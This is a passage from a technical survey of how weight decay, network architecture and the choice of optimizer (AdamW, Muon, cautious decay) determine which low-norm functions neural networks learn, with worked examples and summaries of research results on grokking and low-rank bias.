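Ordinary networks give more encouraging results. Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), studied networks with seven input bits and one to ten hidden layers of 40 units. With suitable initial weights, random networks had a strong bias toward functions whose outputs form a compressible string. When the spread of the initial weights was large enough, this bias became too weak to offset the much greater number of complex functions, and trained networks generalized poorly.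 The bias exists before training and without weight decay, so good generalization in these networks isn't evidence that decay led to a simple solution.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland argue that good generalization requires something close to a universal preference for short programs. They cite the work on ordinary networks as evidence but conclude only that there are "some indications" that modern models have such a preference.

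The networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1 also show that the lowest-norm solution can differ from the typical one. Mingard drew 100 million random networks with four input bits and counted how often each function appeared. Functions with short formulas generally appeared far more often than functions with long ones, so lower norm broadly went with higher frequency. But parity functions were much rarer than other functions with formulas of the same length. Functions with formulas of the same length are equally simple by the measure weight decay uses, but random sampling is much more likely to produce the ones that more networks compute.

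## The view that the architecture decides what low norm favors

Parity over seven bits has a short program but a long formula. It therefore needs only a low norm in an architecture whose norm tracks program length, but a high norm in one whose norm tracks formula length, although weight decay penalizes the squared parameters in both. On this view, predicting which functions weight decay favors requires knowing how the parameters produce the output.

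Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, made the idea precise with the representation cost. Since decay penalizes the square of the norm, it is convenient to write the cost of a function f as

R(f) = the minimum of ½‖w‖² over all parameters w that compute f.

The training loss depends on the parameters only through the function they compute, so among all the parameter settings for one function, the penalized loss is lowest at the one with the smallest norm. Minimizing L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² over parameters therefore amounts to minimizing L(f) + λR(f) over functions, where R(f) is half the smallest ‖w‖² among the settings that compute f. R depends on the architecture, even though the penalty on parameters does not. In layers with batch normalization, for example, shrinking the weights leaves the function unchanged, so their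 norm adds nothing to R.

### Two features that both predict the answer

Suppose the training data contain two examples, the input (1, 2) with target 1 and the input (−1, −2) with target −1. Either feature alone predicts the target perfectly, but the second is twice as large. The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fits both examples exactly when w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.

If w₁ and w₂ are themselves the parameters, weight decay selects the fit with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (0.2, 0.4). On the input (1, 2), the first feature contributes 0.2 to the output and the second contributes 0.8.

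If each weight is instead a product of two parameters, w₁ = u₁v₁ and w₂ = u₂v₂, the model can still compute the same functions. But the penalty ½(u² + v²) is at least |uv|, with equality when u and v have the same magnitude. The smallest penalty for a weight w is therefore |w|, and the penalty on the function becomes |w₁| + |w₂|. Producing an output of 1 takes a penalty of 1 through the small feature but only 0.5 through the large one, so the minimum-norm solution is (0, 0.5), which ignores the small feature.

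On an input where the features have opposite signs, such as (1, −2), the one-layer model outputs 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and the product model outputs −1. Both outputs have the same sign as the larger feature. On (3, −1), where the usually small feature is large, the models output 0.2 and −0.5, so they give opposite answers.

When the features are equal, as in the earlier example with w₁ + w₂ = 1, every pair of nonnegative weights that sum to 1 has the same penalty in the product model. Decay therefore doesn't favor any of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) over the others, and the result depends on the starting point. Suppose u₁ = v₁ and u₂ = v₂ at the start, and the weights are 0.03 and 0.01. The gradient and the decay then multiply all four parameters by the same factor at every step, so the ratio of the weights stays at 3 to 1, and training ends close to (0.75, 0.25). In the one-layer model,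 decay would have removed the difference between the two weights.

Adding a third parameter to each product changes the preference again. The penalty on a weight w is then proportional to |w|^(2/3), so one large weight has a smaller penalty than two small ones with the same sum, even when the features are equal.

| Each weight is | Cost, up to a constant | Lowest-norm fit, equal features | Lowest-norm fit, second feature twice as large |
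|---|---|---|---|
| one parameter | w₁² + w₂² | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| a product of two | \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | any nonnegative split | (0, 0.5) |
| a product of three | \|w₁\|^(2/3) + \|w₂\|^(2/3) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) |

With three factors and unequal features, (1, 0) is also a local minimum of the norm on the zero-loss set. A network that learns to rely on the small feature early in training could therefore stay at (1, 0), even though (0, 0.5) has a lower norm.

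Depth alone doesn't produce these differences. In the product models, each feature has its own chain of parameters, whereas a hidden unit in an ordinary fully connected network can take both features as input. If the unit has input weights p and output weight q, the smallest weight-decay penalty for computing w = qp is ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector. The fit with the shortest weight vector is again (0.2, 0.4), so a fully connected two-layer linear network has the same minimum-norm function as a one-layer model.

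### When a lower norm makes predictions worse

If the architecture determines which functions a network can represent with a low norm, those functions can be wrong for a particular task. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) built an example of what they call misgrokking, in which a network generalizes perfectly and then loses this ability as weight decay lowers its norm.

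Their model is a diagonal linear network, in which each feature has its own weight w = u² − v². The cheapest way to produce w costs ½|w|, so low norm again means a small sum of absolute weights. With large starting parameters, however, training at first behaves as if the penalty were on squared weights. Suppose u and v both start at a large value a. Raising u by δ and lowering v by δ gives

w = (a + δ)² − (a − δ)² = 4aδ.

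The squared distance that the parameters move is 2δ², which is proportional to w². While a is large, small movements are enough to fit the data, and the fit that needs the least movement has the smallest sum of squared weights. Weight decay shrinks a from its starting value α to about αe^(−λt) at time t, so a reaches 1 when t = ln(α)/λ. After that, small movements are no longer enough, and the network moves toward a small sum of absolute weights.

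Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth homogeneous networks. Training follows gradient flow from α times a fixed vector at which the network outputs zero, and λ shrinks as a power of 1/α. Take any constant c between 0 and 1. As α grows, the network at time

(1 − c) ln(α)/λ

computes the same classifier as a maximum-margin linear model on features that the starting parameters determine. At some time between ln(α)/λ and (1 + c) ln(α)/λ, the direction of its parameters comes close to satisfying the first-order conditions for the lowest-norm network with a margin of at least 1 on every example. Since c can be as small as one likes, the switch is sharp compared with the time before it. They prove a parallel result for squared error, with an exact fit in place of the margin.

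The time ln(α)/λ has the same form as Liu and colleagues' formula for the delay, but the theorem also explains why the solution changes at that time. Rescaling a homogeneous classifier's parameters doesn't change which score is highest, so the classifier can give the same answers at any norm, and the size of the norm can't be the whole explanation. However, the theorem excludes ReLU and uses an exponential loss as a stand-in for cross-entropy, and the first-order conditions can hold at points that are not the global minimum.

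Whether the switch helps depends on the data. In one experiment, Lyu and colleagues used inputs with 100,000 coordinates, each 1 or −1, of which only three determined the label. According to their bounds, a classifier with small squared weights needs on the order of 300,000 examples, while one with small absolute weights needs on the order of 100. They trained a network on 256 examples with λ = 0.001. It fit the examples quickly but failed on test data until late in training, when its test accuracy rose to 100 percent.

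To produce misgrokking, Lyu and colleagues drew inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and pushed the two classes apart along a random direction. Such a direction depends a little on many coordinates, so it has a large margin relative to the squared weights, but not necessarily relative to the sum of their absolute values. The network first reached 100 percent test accuracy after training on 32 examples. With more training on the same examples, its accuracy suddenly fell to nearly 50 percent, which is chance. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, a similar loss followed a cut in the training data. Lyu and colleagues designed their task to produce this failure, so the result doesn't show how often it happens elsewhere, but it does rule out the claim that moving a fitted network to lower norm always improves it.

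### Curvature in ReLU networks with one input

Researchers have worked out the representation cost exactly for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one input. A hidden unit contributes a·max(0, wx + b), which is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. The slope changes by |aw| at the kink and, as in the product model, the minimum representation cost of that change is also |aw|.

Savarese and colleagues proved that with an unlimited number of units and no penalty on the biases b, the cost of a function f is

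R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ).

The integral is the total change in slope, counting upward and downward changes alike. The other term is the smallest weight penalty needed to produce the function's overall tilt using only ReLU units. A straight line with slope 1 has no kinks but still has a penalty of 2, because building it takes two units, one for each side of zero.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes all the minimum-norm fits when the network also has a linear part, a straight line that it can add without penalty. The norm then depends only on the total change in slope. The shape of a minimum-norm fit depends on whether the slope rises or falls at each data point when the points are connected with straight lines. Between two neighboring points where the slope rises, the fit may be any suitably bounded convex curve, one that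 bends only upward. Between two where it falls, the fit bends only downward. If the slope rises at one and falls at the other, or doesn't change at one of them, the fit must be a straight line between them. Beyond the data, the outermost segments continue straight.

For example, a network might be trained on the values of x(x − 1)/2 at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The straight lines connecting these points have slopes of 0, 1 and 2, so the slope changes by 2 in total. The function 2·max(0, x − 1.5) passes through the same four points with a single kink, and its slope also changes by 2 in total.

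| Input | True value | Straight lines between points | Single kink at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 17 |
| −5 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Between the data points, both fits stay fairly close to the true function. Hanin proved that if the true function is never steeper than L, and the training data are its exact values at m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, then every minimum-norm fit is within 2L/m of it on that interval. No method could guarantee much better from the same information. Far from the data, both fits are badly wrong, because minimum-norm fits continue in a straight line whatever the true function does.

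Even the straight continuation beyond the data depends on the unpenalized linear part. Take two data points on the line y = x, at x = 0 and x = 1. With the unpenalized linear part, the line has zero penalty and is the minimum-norm fit. Without it, the line has a penalty of 2, while max(0, x) and min(x, 1) both fit the points with a penalty of 1. At x = 2, these two functions output 2 and 1, respectively.

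The penalty on biases has a similar effect. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that penalizing them, again with a free linear part, changes the cost to

R(f) = ∫√(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx.

When biases are penalized too, a kink adds more to the penalty the farther it is from zero. In the example above, the fit that joins the points with straight lines has kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2, for a total penalty of √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65. The fit with a single kink of size 2 at x = 1.5 has a penalty of about 3.61, and it is now the only minimum-norm fit. Boursier and Flammarion proved that the minimum-norm fit to n points is always unique under this penalty and has at most n − 1 kinks. Under certain conditions on the data, no other fit has fewer kinks. Without the penalty on biases, some minimum-norm fits have infinitely many kinks.

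The ties also appear in training. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points, without penalizing the biases and with λ = 0.00001. Both networks reached the lowest possible norm but computed visibly different functions between the points, so knowing the norm was not enough to predict the output. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that whether the biases are penalized often matters less in practice, because gradient descent updates biases like other parameters and may implicitly keep them small.

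### Several inputs and more layers

With several inputs, a ReLU unit creates a crease instead of a kink. In two dimensions, the crease is a straight line across the whole plane, and the slope changes by the same amount everywhere along it. A function whose creases stop partway across the plane therefore needs many other units to cancel the rest of each crease.

In *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) derived the smallest sum of squared weights that a network with one hidden layer and d inputs needs to represent a given function. They used the Radon transform, the basis of CT scanning, which replaces a function with its totals over all flat slices. When the function is smooth enough and d is odd, one can compute this minimum, up to a constant factor, by differentiating the slice totals d + 1 times with respect to the slice's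 position and adding up the absolute values over all slices. With one input, this reduces to the total change in slope.

The norm needed to represent a smooth bump of fixed height and radius ε is proportional to 1/ε, so halving the radius doubles the norm. A network that memorizes one exceptional example without affecting nearby inputs needs such a bump, which is one reason memorization can require a high norm. Under the same formula, some simple functions also require a high norm. Ongie and colleagues proved that with two or more inputs, the required norm is generally infinite for piecewise linear functions that are zero outside a bounded region, so networks with one hidden layer cannot approximate these functions arbitrarily well with a bounded norm.

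The pyramid

max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|)

is such a function, because its creases stop at its base. A second hidden layer makes it cheap. The first layer computes |x₁| and |x₂| with two ReLU units each, and a single unit in the next layer does the rest. The pyramid has a short program in either case, but its representation cost falls from infinity to a small number when the network gains a layer. Ongie and colleagues presented a separation of this kind as the first between two depths based on norm instead of on the number of units.

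### The pull toward low rank

With several outputs, a linear layer is a matrix, and a network often multiplies two matrices directly. A matrix stretches its inputs by certain factors along perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of them that are not zero. The cheapest way to write a matrix W as a product ABᵀ has a cost of

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) = the sum of the singular values of W.

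This sum, called the nuclear norm, plays the same role as the sum of absolute weights in the product model. Penalizing it tends to set small singular values to exactly zero, which lowers the rank.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, derived the effect of weight decay on a linear network trained with squared error on uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs. If the best fit without decay has a singular value s, then with decay of strength λ a single matrix learns s/(1 + λ), while a product of two matrices learns s − λ, or zero if s is below λ. With λ = 0.4, the two architectures learn the following values:

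| Singular value in the data | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single matrix | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Product of two matrices | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The single matrix keeps all five patterns in weaker form, while the product loses two of them completely.

Kobayashi and colleagues also proved that weight decay can begin to favor low rank long before training converges. For a given product of A and B, the penalty on the two matrices is smallest when AᵀA = BᵀB. Under gradient flow, the loss changes both sides of this equation by the same amount, so only decay affects the difference between them, which shrinks as e^(−2λt). As long as A and B stay bounded, the penalty on the two matrices therefore quickly becomes a penalty on the singular values of their product.

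In matrix completion, the task can require low rank. Lyu and colleagues trained a factored model on 5 percent of the entries of a 97 × 97 multiplication table, which has rank 1. Their theorem predicts that the model first fills in zeros for all the missing entries. The model fit the known entries after about ten steps, but its error on the missing ones dropped sharply only after about a million steps. With their settings, ln(α)/λ corresponds to roughly 230,000 steps, so the formula gives the order of magnitude at best. For low-rank tables with enough known entries, they proved that gradient flow from a slightly randomized start eventually reaches the global minimum and nearly recovers the table.

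Attention layers in transformers contain two such products. The query-key product determines how strongly each position in a text attends to every other position, and the value-projection product determines what information passes between them. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the rank of each product as the share of its singular values, counted from the largest, needed to reach 95 percent of their total. In a language model with 125 million parameters, stronger decay on the attention layers lowered the rank of both products. The common setting of λ = 0.1 lowered both ranks noticeably compared with no decay, and a vision transformer showed the same pattern.

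The lower rank had little effect on the language model's quality. With λ = 0.1 on the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without decay on attention, 11.67 with λ = 0.1 and 11.70 with λ = 0.25. Decay on the other layers, which aren't part of these products, changed perplexity more.

Larger and more recent experiments found a weaker effect. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained language models with about a billion parameters and found that λ = 0.1 left both attention products close to full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but barely changed that of the value-projection product. In some of their models, the rank of the value-projection product collapsed at even higher values of λ, and performance dropped with it. These results are consistent with the theory, because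 a nuclear norm penalty removes only those singular values that reduce the loss by less than they add to the penalty. But the theory can't predict the rank of a trained model without information about the data.

Han and colleagues also found that models trained with stronger decay than usual learned new tasks better in later training, and conjectured that lower rank in the query-key product contributes to this. These models also had more clearly separated internal representations and overfit their training data less, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of rank.

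### Rank in deeper networks

In a product of K matrices, the weight decay penalty on a singular value s is proportional to s^(2/K). With ten matrices, the penalty on a singular value of 10 is only 2.5 times the penalty on one of 0.1, although the value is a hundred times as large. As K grows, the total penalty becomes nearly proportional to the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of the product.

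Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026) proved in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks* that when training with weight decay comes to rest, every weight matrix in a deep linear network with a single output has rank at most one. The gradient for each matrix is a column vector times a row vector, so its rank is at most one. When training stops, this gradient exactly balances the decay, so the weight matrix is a multiple of the gradient.

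However, this does not determine which function the network learns. A linear function with one output uses only one direction in its input, so rank-one matrices can compute any such function. The minimum parameter norm needed to compute the function depends only on the length of its weight vector, so the minimum-norm fit is the same as for a one-layer model. In the example with unequal features, it would again be (0.2, 0.4). A preference for low-rank parameters is therefore not always a preference for simpler functions.

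For nonlinear networks, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori bounded a softer measure, the stable rank, which they define as the norm of a matrix divided by its largest singular value. For a ReLU network at a nonzero global minimum of the penalized logistic loss, the average of 1/(stable rank) over the layers is at least √λ. With λ = 0.01, a typical stable rank is then at most 10. With λ = 0.0001, the limit is 100, but the stable rank of an m × m matrix cannot exceed √m, so the bound only constrains networks with layers more than 10,000 units wide.

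Their experiments agree with the direction of the result. In a small network with two hidden layers of ten units, the stable rank fell as λ rose, even where the network misclassified many of its training examples. The researchers also report low stable ranks in two public language models, Phi-2 and GPT-J. This is weaker evidence that decay lowers the rank, because they didn't compare these models with versions trained without decay, and by their definition even a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has a stable rank of at most 64.

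Symmetry in the architecture can also lead weight decay to favor networks that use less of their capacity. For example, two hidden units in a standard layer are interchangeable. If a weight is 3 in one unit and the corresponding weight is 1 in the other, replacing both with their average lowers the sum of their squares from 10 to 8. Decay therefore favors making the units identical whenever this doesn't raise the loss, and two identical units can compute nothing that one couldn't. Gradient descent can't separate them again, because they receive identical updates.

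Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization*, changed this preference without changing the set of functions that the network can compute. They made decay pull the parameters toward a fixed random point near zero instead of toward zero. Two identical units then normally have different targets, so decay pulls them apart. They proved that, under mild conditions, if the network has only countably many symmetries of this kind, the change removes all of them from the penalized loss. They tested it on handwritten digits with networks in which some hidden units started out identical. Under ordinary training, networks that started with more identical units got stuck at a higher loss. With the shifted decay, the initial number of identical units did not affect the result.

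## Whether real training runs reach low-norm solutions

The results on representation cost describe networks whose norm is as low as the training data allow, or at least lower than that of any nearby network. A training run reaches such a network only if its loss comes close to zero, it then continues long enough for decay to act, and its optimizer favors a small Euclidean norm. The efficiency account of grokking requires less time, because a rule can replace a memorized table before the norm stops falling. The claim that the lowest-norm network is the simplest requires training to reach the global minimum, because Musat's theorem applies only there. None of these conditions has to be met if decay helps by changing the course of training, as D'Angelo and colleagues hold.

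### How long decay takes

Under decoupled decay, a weight that receives no gradient halves every ln 2/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the common decay coefficient λ = 0.1, halving takes about 23,000 steps, compared with about 700 in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment.

Pretraining runs are not always much longer than the 23,000-step half-life. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious Weight Decay*, trained models with a billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). At one million tokens per step, such a run would take 100,000 steps, or a little over four half-lives. At four million tokens per step, it would take 25,000 steps, or about one half-life.

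These figures are for a constant learning rate. In practice the rate usually falls during training, which slows decoupled decay by the same factor. The table shows how much of an unused weight is left at the end of training under three schedules that all peak at 3 × 10⁻⁴, with λ = 0.1. The last two warm up over the first tenth of training.

| Training steps | Constant rate | Constant until a final fall over the last fifth | Cosine-shaped fall to zero |
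|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 47% | 53% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 8% | 22% |
| 400,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.2% |

We can also compare runs by adding up ηλ over all the steps. Nanda and colleagues' network generalized after a total of about 10, and the networks in Truong and colleagues' delay experiments after 1.3 to 2.1. A pretraining run of 100,000 steps with the cosine schedule reaches 1.5, and one of 25,000 steps reaches 0.4. So a long run has time to move part of the way toward lower norm, but a short one barely begins to. Raising λ to 1.0, as Han and colleagues did, would give ten times as much decay in the same number of steps.

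Image classifiers show the same slowness. In *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021) switched decay on only after epoch 50, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The norm then took many epochs to fall to that of networks trained with decay from the start. This late decay brought little benefit, whereas decay that stopped at epoch 50 worked about as well as decay throughout. When Bjorck and colleagues trained without decay but rescaled the weights after each epoch to match the norms of the other runs, they roughly reproduced the accuracy of each schedule. Nearly all the layers used batch normalization, so decay probably helped by changing the effective learning rate. At least in these networks, the benefit did not depend on a long decline in the norm after the network had fitted the data.

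### What AdamW keeps small

Adam divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If a gradient keeps the same sign and size, the result is 1 or −1, however large or small the gradient is. AdamW, which is Adam with decoupled decay, then takes the step

w ← (1 − ηλ)w ± η,

which comes to rest at w = ±1/λ. No steady push can hold a weight beyond that.

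*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) turned this observation into a theorem. If AdamW uses the full training set at every step and converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. At such a point, every weight inside the bound has zero gradient, and gradient descent would push any weight on the bound further out. The theorem requires that the learning rate never rise and that its sum over all steps be infinite. It also requires that the running average of the gradient have a memory no longer than that of the squared gradient, and Xie and Li give a counterexample where it is longer.

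For λ = 0.1 the bound is 10. Every perfect fit whose weights are all below 10 in absolute value has zero gradient and therefore meets the conditions, so the theorem doesn't determine which of them training reaches. The bound also barely limits the Euclidean norm, since a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with every entry at 10 has a norm of 40,960.

Still, AdamW can reach a different perfect fit from gradient descent with decay. In the earlier example, the second feature is twice as large as the first, so the perfect fits satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, but Adam's rescaling cancels the factor of two, so both weights receive the same gradient-based update at every step. Only decay changes the difference between them, shrinking it to zero. Apart from small oscillations, AdamW ends at (1/3, 1/3), the perfect fit whose largest weight is smallest. Gradient descent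 with weak decay ends near (0.2, 0.4), the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. On the unseen input (3, −2), the first model outputs 0.33 and the second −0.2.

This calculation works because all the gradients lie along one line, and such a simple result isn't guaranteed in a large network. But it shows how the optimizer can change which function weight decay selects. Unlike gradient descent's steps, Adam's equal steps are not perpendicular to the line of perfect fits, so Adam itself moves the weights along that line.

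Adding the squared-norm penalty to the loss instead, so that Adam also rescales the penalty's gradient, restores the preference for low Euclidean norm. This coupled version can converge only where ∇L(w) + λw = 0, the same condition as for gradient descent. Bjorck and colleagues found a practical drawback: Adam's running averages mix the two gradients, and the penalty's gradient can overwhelm that of the training loss. In language and reinforcement-learning tasks, decoupling made λ easier to tune but gave no better results than a well-tuned penalty.

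Random sampling of the training examples adds a further complication. Suppose that a weight has no useful effect and its gradient is pure noise. Adam rescales the noise to a typical size of 1, so the weight takes random steps of about η while decay pulls it back. The two balance at a typical size of

√(η/(2λ)),

or about 0.039 for the settings above. A billion such weights would have a norm of roughly 1,200. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowers the balance point to 0.012, but it also lengthens the half-life to 231,000 steps, so the weights may never get there. Useless weights in a real run therefore stay small but don't disappear.

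### Muon and cautious decay

Muon is a newer optimizer that competes with AdamW for pretraining language models. For each weight matrix, it averages the gradients over recent steps and sets all the singular values of that average to 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction it acts on. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, proved that decoupled weight decay limits each matrix's spectral norm (its largest singular value) to 1/λ. If a matrix starts above this limit, the excess shrinks at least as fast as it would under decay alone, and once the matrix is within the limit it stays there. Under further assumptions about the learning rate and the loss, training converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss within this limit.

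With λ = 0.1, this limit on the largest singular value allows a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to have a Euclidean norm of up to 640, much less than AdamW's bound allows. But the limit doesn't favor setting the other singular values to zero. The argument that decay favors low-rank products depends on the sum of the singular values, so applying it to Muon would require further proof.

Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, report that without decoupled decay, the spectral norms of weight matrices drift upward during training with Muon. They traced the drift to growth in the matrices' row lengths. Directly controlling those lengths prevented the drift and made the results less sensitive to λ, so decay under Muon works partly by limiting the scale of the matrices.

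Cautious weight decay, which Chen and colleagues proposed for AdamW, Muon and similar optimizers, also changes which solutions training tends to reach. It shrinks a weight only when the optimizer's update also moves that weight toward zero. Ordinary decay can hold a network slightly away from a minimum of the loss, but with the cautious version, training can settle only where the gradient of the original loss is zero. Once the network reaches the set of such points, it moves along that set for as long as it can without increasing the size of any weight.

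Cautious decay can stop well before the minimum-norm solution. In the two-parameter model with w₁ + w₂ = 1, training without decay ended at (1.2, −0.2). From there, cautious decay can shrink both weights until the network approaches (1, 0). It stops there because moving further toward (0.5, 0.5) would make w₂ larger, while ordinary decay continues to (0.5, 0.5). Cautious decay can end at any pair of nonnegative weights that sum to 1, depending on the starting point.

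In the billion-parameter runs, the two kinds of decay gave the following losses on held-out text:

| Optimizer | No decay | Tuned ordinary decay | Cautious decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.70 | 2.65 | 2.56 |
| Muon | 2.62 | 2.51 | 2.42 |

In a separate comparison on models of about the same size, ordinary decay under AdamW gave the smallest final norm and no decay the largest. Cautious decay gave the lowest loss, though its norm fell between the two. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of which weights to shrink matters, because skipping decay at random, as often as cautious decay skips it, gave a higher loss of 2.82 under AdamW. That control is hard to interpret because skipping decay at random should act much like a smaller λ, yet it did worse than both no decay and full decay. *IMU-1* (2026), a recipe for pretraining small language models, nevertheless includes cautious decay.

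### One algorithm, different circuits

The optimizer can also change how a network carries out a rule without changing the rule. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, varying the optimizer and the method that computes each neuron's learning signal. In every combination that grokked, the network learned the same algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described as rotation around a circle.

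The networks differed in how many neurons they used. If aⱼ is the length of the vector of weights leading out of neuron j, the effective number of neurons is

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

In a layer of 256 neurons, the effective number of neurons is 256 if all of them have equally strong outgoing weights, and 1 if only one neuron has nonzero outgoing weights. Standard training with Adam and a coupled penalty gave about 154. Sager and colleagues then rescaled the gradient of each neuron's incoming weights so that all the neurons received equally strong signals, without changing the direction of any neuron's gradient. The effective number rose to about 254. Training loss and parameter norm changed by at most a few percent, but test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, the same rescaling raised the effective number from 332 to 2,046.

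Adam largely ignores a constant rescaling of the gradient it receives, so the intervention mattered because it changed the size of each neuron's loss gradient relative to the decay term that coupled decay adds to it. Neurons whose gradients are too weak to offset decay drop out, and equalizing the gradients keeps them in use. Two controls support this explanation. Rescaling only each neuron's decay term had the same effect as equalizing the gradients, while equalizing the gradients and rescaling decay along with them left the circuit concentrated.

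The norm barely changed, so it can't be used to distinguish these circuits, although they behave differently in later training. When Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on subtraction, the concentrated network needed 640 epochs to reach 90 percent test accuracy. The distributed one needed 1,540, about as many as a network trained from scratch. Much of the concentrated network's advantage came from its nearly unused neurons, which were available for the new task.

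Coupled decay partly causes this concentration. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with a coupled penalty left 24 percent of the neurons in the fully connected layers nearly unused, while AdamW left 0.9 percent nearly unused and reached a lower loss. Small circuits found in networks trained with coupled decay are therefore weak evidence that AdamW would produce small circuits in large models.

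### Norm left over after grokking

In the same experiments, Sager and colleagues directly measured how far training gets in the slide toward lower norm. They measured the length of the part of the weight vector that lies along directions in which small changes leave all the training outputs the same. The slide stops only when this length, the leftover norm, reaches zero.

The component of the weight vector in these directions had a norm of about 30 at the start of training. After 15,000 epochs, that norm averaged between 5.3 and 8.5 for the learning rules that grokked and between 26 and 135 for those that only memorized. The total norm of the networks that grokked was between 13 and 27, so a fifth or more of the length of their weight vectors still lay in these directions. These networks generalized well although they had not yet reached even a local minimum of the norm.

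The learning rules that led networks to memorize also used weight decay. Several of them replaced the loss gradient with another signal, such as one sent backward through fixed random matrices instead of the network's own weights. Such a signal can push the weights along the flat directions, which the true gradient never does. If the push is constant, decay balances it when the leftover norm equals the strength of the push divided by λ, so the network never reaches the low-norm solutions, however long it trains.

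Leftover norm separated the learning rules well but predicted the outcomes of individual runs poorly. At epoch 300, every network in the comparison of rules had fit its training data and none had generalized. Those that later grokked all had less leftover norm at that point than any of those that never did. But when Sager and colleagues lowered λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 in the standard rule, all five networks still grokked, even though their leftover norm at epoch 300 was 31.3, higher than that of some networks that never generalized. Under another rule, no threshold separated the runs that grokked from the rest.

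These experiments can't be compared with the half-lives above, which apply to decoupled decay. With η and λ both at 0.001, decoupled decay would need about 690,000 steps to halve an unused weight, but the standard network grokked within 1,500. With coupled decay, Adam also rescales the decay term, so a weight with no other gradient shrinks by roughly η per step at first, almost regardless of λ. Coupled decay can therefore shrink unused weights far faster than AdamW does at the same settings.

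### Training that never reaches zero loss

Most large language models see most of their training text only about once, so they have little chance to memorize it. The same opening words can also continue in many ways, so even a perfect predictor would have a positive loss. AdamW's best loss in the billion-parameter runs was 2.56, which corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 8 percent for the correct next token. The slow phase of the two-phase theorem begins only when the gradient has almost vanished, and single-pass pretraining doesn't reach that point. Decay can still reduce the norm in directions that don't affect the loss, but in other directions a substantial gradient opposes it.

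D'Angelo and colleagues conclude that in this setting weight decay works entirely through optimization. In their single-pass training experiments, it was equivalent to changing the effective learning rate and lowered the training loss, whereas a penalty that mainly restricted what the model could learn should raise it. They also found that decay keeps training stable in bfloat16. The losses that Chen and colleagues report in a separate comparison fit this account. Training without decay progressed faster midway but leveled off earlier and finished with a higher loss.

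Repeated passes over a small dataset come closer to the conditions that the low-norm theories assume. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image classifier on between 10,000 and 5 million images while keeping the amount of training fixed, so the number of passes ranged from 500 on the smallest dataset to one on the largest. With many passes, the networks reached zero training error with or without decay, but those with decay made fewer errors on test images. With a single pass, errors on training and test images were about equal, so there was no overfitting to prevent, and decay mainly sped up training and slightly improved accuracy.

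Even with many passes over the training data, networks with the same low norm could differ in test error. In another experiment, D'Angelo and colleagues trained classifiers with the same λ but different initial learning rates, then lowered all the rates to the same small value. The networks ended with the same training loss and the same norm, but those that had started with a large learning rate made fewer test errors. The networks had settled at the norm determined by their settings, but that norm did not determine which function they computed.

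They argue that decay stops the cross-entropy loss from approaching zero, which keeps SGD's random noise from dying out. They conjecture that at a large learning rate, this noise acts like an extra penalty on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the parameters. In support, they found that combinations of η and λ with the same product gave similar test errors. That result doesn't rule out an explanation based on norm, because the half-life of an unused weight depends on the same product. The networks with equal norms and different test errors are stronger evidence.

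### When decay pushes a network out of the zero-loss set

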